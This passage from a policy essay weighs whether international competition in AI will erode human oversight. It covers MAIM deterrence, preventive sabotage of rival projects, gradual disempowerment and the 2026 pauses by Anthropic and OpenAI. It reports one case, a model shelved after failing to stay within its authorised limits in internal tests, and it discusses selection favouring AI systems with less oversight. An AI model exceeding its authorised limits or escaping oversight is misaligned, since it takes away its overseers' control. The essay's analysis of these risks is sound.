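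Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned its lead in AI into a permanent advantage. States would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone had proposed MAIM, and the right measures could turn that impulse into deterrence. This is a good answer to critics who think rejecting MAIM would remove the danger, but it does not show that the threats would work. The original paper suggested monitoring rivals through spies and through inspections in which AI would check a project without revealing its secrets, but no government has yet opened its most advanced AI projects to a rival in this way.

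A vague threshold can still deter. Reagan's nuclear policy, for example, deliberately left Soviet planners unsure how the United States would respond to an attack. But Soviet leaders would have known that they had launched one, whereas the managers of an AI company might cross a rival's threshold without realising it.

### Prevention with a closing window

Hendrycks and Khoja write that states would threaten to sabotage "preemptively" any projects they saw as "imminent threats". By the definitions used for nuclear war, this is mostly prevention rather than preemption, since the rival is not about to attack. Israel had a similar preventive motive when it bombed an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. Burdette and Demelash also treat sabotage of AI projects as prevention in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. *Promoting Stability on the Path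 to Superintelligence* notes that great powers facing such threats have sometimes started preventive wars.

Preemption could follow, since a state might bomb a rival's data centres if it thought the rival was about to bomb its own or to disarm it with a finished system. Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection as Fearon and Mueller, warns that a state may feel it must strike first if it believes a rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent. That motive is preventive while the rival is only gaining the ability to attack, but it would very quickly become preemptive if leaders thought the rival meant to use that ability.

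A government considering whether to sabotage a rival's AI project can wait and learn more, but it may lose the chance to act. Suppose it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the project will let the rival dominate it, and it will know for certain in six months. Being dominated would be a loss of 100, and sabotage would bring a loss of 15 from retaliation and other damage. If it sabotages the project now, with an 80 per cent chance of success, its expected loss is 19. If it waits, it will need to resort to sabotage only if the threat turns out to be real.

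| Chance that sabotage will still work in six months | Expected loss from waiting |
|---|---|
| 80% | 7 |
| 50% | 13 |
| 20% | 19 |
| 0% | 20 |

Waiting is better as long as sabotage will still have more than a one-in-five chance of working. The government has reason to hurry only if that chance is about to fall to almost nothing, perhaps because the rival is moving its computers underground. This is close to Schelling's fourth condition, but the deadline is measured in months. Even if AI research ran ten times faster, six months would shrink to about 18 days, which is enough time for a cabinet to meet. Fear of a rival's lead may be a reason for sabotage, but since the cabinet has time to decide, that fear doesn't justify letting a machine give the order.

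A government can also reduce what it stands to lose. If it would lose 50 instead of 100 when the rival succeeds, its expected loss would be 10 if it never attacked and 17 if it attacked now. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, however the race goes. Their plan is not meant to win the race or slow it down. Of the proposals discussed here, it is the closest to Schelling's remedy of making it safe to wait.

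Sarah Kreps and Brundage disagree about whether a faster race would help. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close a rival is, so a fast and open race might be safer than a slow and secretive one. Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous because it leads companies and governments to cut corners on safety. In the example above, learning the truth sooner would help, but only if the chance to act on it did not disappear just as quickly. Kreps's argument also depends on the race being open, and fierce competitors have good reasons to keep secrets.

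### Falling behind a little at a time

The claim that competition will eliminate human oversight does not depend on a war or a sudden breakthrough. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of society through small steps that each seem reasonable. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives ordinary people some power over both. If machines do this work better or more cheaply, an organisation that keeps people in their old roles is at a competitive disadvantage. As organisations replace them, people also lose some of the power they would need to reverse the change.

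Hendrycks had made a related argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Evolution needs variation, some way of passing on traits, and differences in how successfully they spread. AI systems meet all three conditions, since developers build many versions, base new ones on old ones, and keep those that perform best. If a firm that lets its AI act freely wins customers from one that checks every decision, other firms will copy it. The systems with the most freedom may become the most common, although nobody intended this.

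Most of Schelling's conditions are missing here. A bank whose staff check each loan does not fear a sudden, destructive attack by a rival. It has no warning system that could give a false alarm, and if it waits a month to see how automated lending works elsewhere, it can still adopt the technology the month after. The bank does face something like the second condition, since it cannot be sure that its rivals will hold back, but otherwise it faces only the steady disadvantage of being slower.

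*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such gradual scenarios and notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This is a large assumption, because people have the most power to interrupt the process at the beginning, when organisations still depend on them.

### Could a steady cost still force delegation?

A small disadvantage can grow large over time. Suppose two firms start with equal shares of a market. One improves its product by 5 per cent a month, and the other, which keeps human review, by 4 per cent. If market share is proportional to quality, the slower firm's share falls to 41 per cent after three years and 24 per cent after ten. The slower firm never has to make a decision within minutes, but its investors may replace its managers long before the ten years are over.

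Oversight can also save more than it costs. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that the value of AI depends on how much of the benefit remains after accidents, misuse and wider disruption. Suppose human review costs a firm 5 per cent of its output each year and removes a one-in-ten annual chance of an accident that would cost 60 per cent of a year's output. The review then saves the firm an average of 6 per cent a year, for a net gain of 1 per cent.

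Even so, the careful firm may lose out to its competitors. If ten rivals skip review, about six of them will have no accident in the next five years. Those six will have grown faster than the careful firm, and customers may conclude that review was a waste of money. Firms that copy them will also lose the staff who knew how to review the work, so a firm that later regrets delegating may be unable to go back quickly.

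These pressures could weaken oversight over years, but a firm can resist them for a while, and a government can change them by holding every firm to the same rules. They become much more urgent if the winner takes everything, because a firm that falls behind cannot catch up later. RAND has modelled the decision to speed up AGI as a trade-off between the perceived benefits of moving first and the perceived risks. A government that believes moving first would bring a decisive strategic advantage will rate the benefits very highly, and may accept risks it would otherwise refuse. Much of the urgency in the case against human oversight therefore comes from this belief, which is also a premise of MAIM.

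### What the laboratories did in 2026

AI companies handed over a lot of work to their own systems in 2026. In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that within four years AI had gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. In September, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined research tasks lasting a few days, while people still set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the system completed successfully.

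The same companies also held back several models.

| When | Company | What it held back |
|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | Release of its Mythos model |
| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| September | OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| November | Anthropic | Early training of its next model, until at least January |

Siegler (2026) noted in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that there already seemed to be a lull in August, although the companies had no formal agreement to slow down. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that safety work could keep up. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed. The same month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within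 its authorised limits in internal tests.

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had postponed pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay, and that it would last longer if the company was not satisfied with its security progress by January. Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety-related work, and smaller research projects continued.

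Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal the same day. They wanted a flexible limit on how far AI could exceed human intelligence. Companies could raise the limit only after proving that their safeguards were good enough for the next level. Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future.

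### Why the pauses do not settle the matter

Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped some of their most important work and were still leading companies afterwards, so competition did not strictly force them to keep going. Anthropic also delayed its work without waiting for rivals to do the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* says that Anthropic's first slowdown pledge, in June, applied only if every rival joined in.

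But a company that holds back for safety may lose ground to competitors even though nobody forces it to race. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. Tech Trenches quotes a post in which Amodei said that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back. Both OpenAI and Anthropic now want rules that bind the whole industry. OpenAI's stated reason, according to UA.News, is that cautious companies would otherwise lose to rivals that ignored the risks, which is the fifth step of the speed argument.

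The November delay is also weak evidence by itself. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when training starts, and that the company decides for itself when it is ready. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including new versions of two models ten days before its shares began trading on 19 November. The prospectus supports Anthropic's account, since it disclosed a delay of more than a month in October and a false statement there would carry legal risks. UA.News reports that the shares rose 16 per cent on the day of the announcement, but a stock index was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy.

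A six-week pause is also weak evidence about a disadvantage that builds up over ten years. Most of these measures delayed training or release while AI carried out a growing share of the research, so a company can slow down and delegate more at the same time.

One of Anthropic's measures limits delegation directly. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days, with exceptions for safety work. If a new generation of models arrived every six months, companies could not use it to help build the next one until a third to a half of the way through the cycle. Like fail-safe, the rule separates two decisions, here building a model and relying on it, so that people have time to find out what they have built. However, Diario TI's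 *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei calls his company's measures experiments and does not promise to keep them permanently.

### How long a leader can wait

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still describes stopping AI development as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. He wants the United States to cooperate with China on safety but keep its restrictions on exports to China. So he accepts that companies can slow down, but only as far as the American lead allows.

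If the American lead is six months and China does not slow down too, a six-week pause uses up almost a quarter of that lead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, objects that making the risks very small would take many years, far longer than the lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China was determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the race.

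Like submarines, a lead in AI gives its owner time to wait, but it does not reassure the other side as submarines do. If the United States extends its lead by denying China chips, American companies can be more careful, but China has more reason to rush or to consider sabotage. Better security against theft could have the same effect, since it may also make American projects harder to sabotage quietly.

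Within one country, a government could remove much of the disadvantage of restraint by slowing every company at once, as an exchange can pause all its traders. UA.News reports that a private agreement among companies to slow down might count as an illegal cartel, and that OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether it would be lawful. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, recommend an "AI cartel" in which leading states and companies would enforce standards that make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI.

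The American government had taken only modest steps by early December. The White House had planned to vet leading models before release and had backed a voluntary accord that, according to Amodei, encouraged companies to admit outside evaluators. President Trump and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips for training new models, were both sceptical of calls to slow down. The United States had also agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. It let each government warn the other about a dangerous system but gave neither a way to make the other stop training one.
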